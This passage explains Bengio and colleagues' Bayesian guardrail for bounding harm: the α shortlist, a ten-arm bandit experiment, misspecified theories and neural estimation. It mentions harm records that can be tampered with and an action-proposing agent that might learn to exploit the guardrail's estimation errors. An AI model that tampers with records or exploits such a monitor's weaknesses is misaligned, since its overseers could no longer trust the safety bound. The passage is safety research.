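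Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound, which multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. After the first 100 seconds, this bound is 0.11, far above 0.0014. The bound can exceed 1, in which case it is uninformative. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the division is unnecessary once there is enough data, but the theorem does not give the amount needed.

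A smaller α makes the method more cautious. At α = 1, only the most probable theory remains. With a finite list, as α approaches 0, the shortlist grows to include every theory that the data have not completely ruled out, and the guardrail uses the worst case over all of them. Using that worst case is the same as conditioning every member of a credal set and taking the upper probability.

### What the guardrail cost in an experiment

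Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a bandit problem with ten arms. The average reward of each arm depends on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

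When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

The theoretical guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. For 95% confidence with 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The objection about useless bounds therefore applies to the Bayesian method too, and Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as an open problem. The threshold for rejecting an action also has to be low. Even with the true theory, a guardrail that allowed a 10% risk at every step could lead to an explosion in 93% of full-length episodes.

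### If the true theory is not on the list

All these bounds assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability. Suppose the pedestrian is a saboteur who sees faults, but both theories on the list describe people who do not see them. No amount of data from seconds without faults will add the missing theory, and the bound of 0.0014 can be too low by a factor of 20.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about harm. For example, a saboteur who steps out at the normal rate except during a fault would look almost exactly like a careful pedestrian.

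The record of harm can be misleading too. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the system records it. The two agree until someone tampers with the record, so earlier data cannot tell them apart. With a small enough α, both stay on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can reject an action that would lead to tampering.

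A credal set needs a similar assumption, since its worst case is valid only if the set contains the truth. But the set can include every reaction to a fault without describing each one or giving it a prior probability. A Bayesian modeller has to divide the prior among these reactions, and the smaller each share is, the smaller α must be. Bengio and colleagues hope to work with partial explanations, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesianism already allows such partial hypotheses by making each one a credal set.

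Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks and to search for the cautious theory while the system runs. If an estimate misses the most harmful plausible theory, the bound on harm will be too low, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit such errors. A verifier who relied on this guardrail would need a separate bound on the estimation error.
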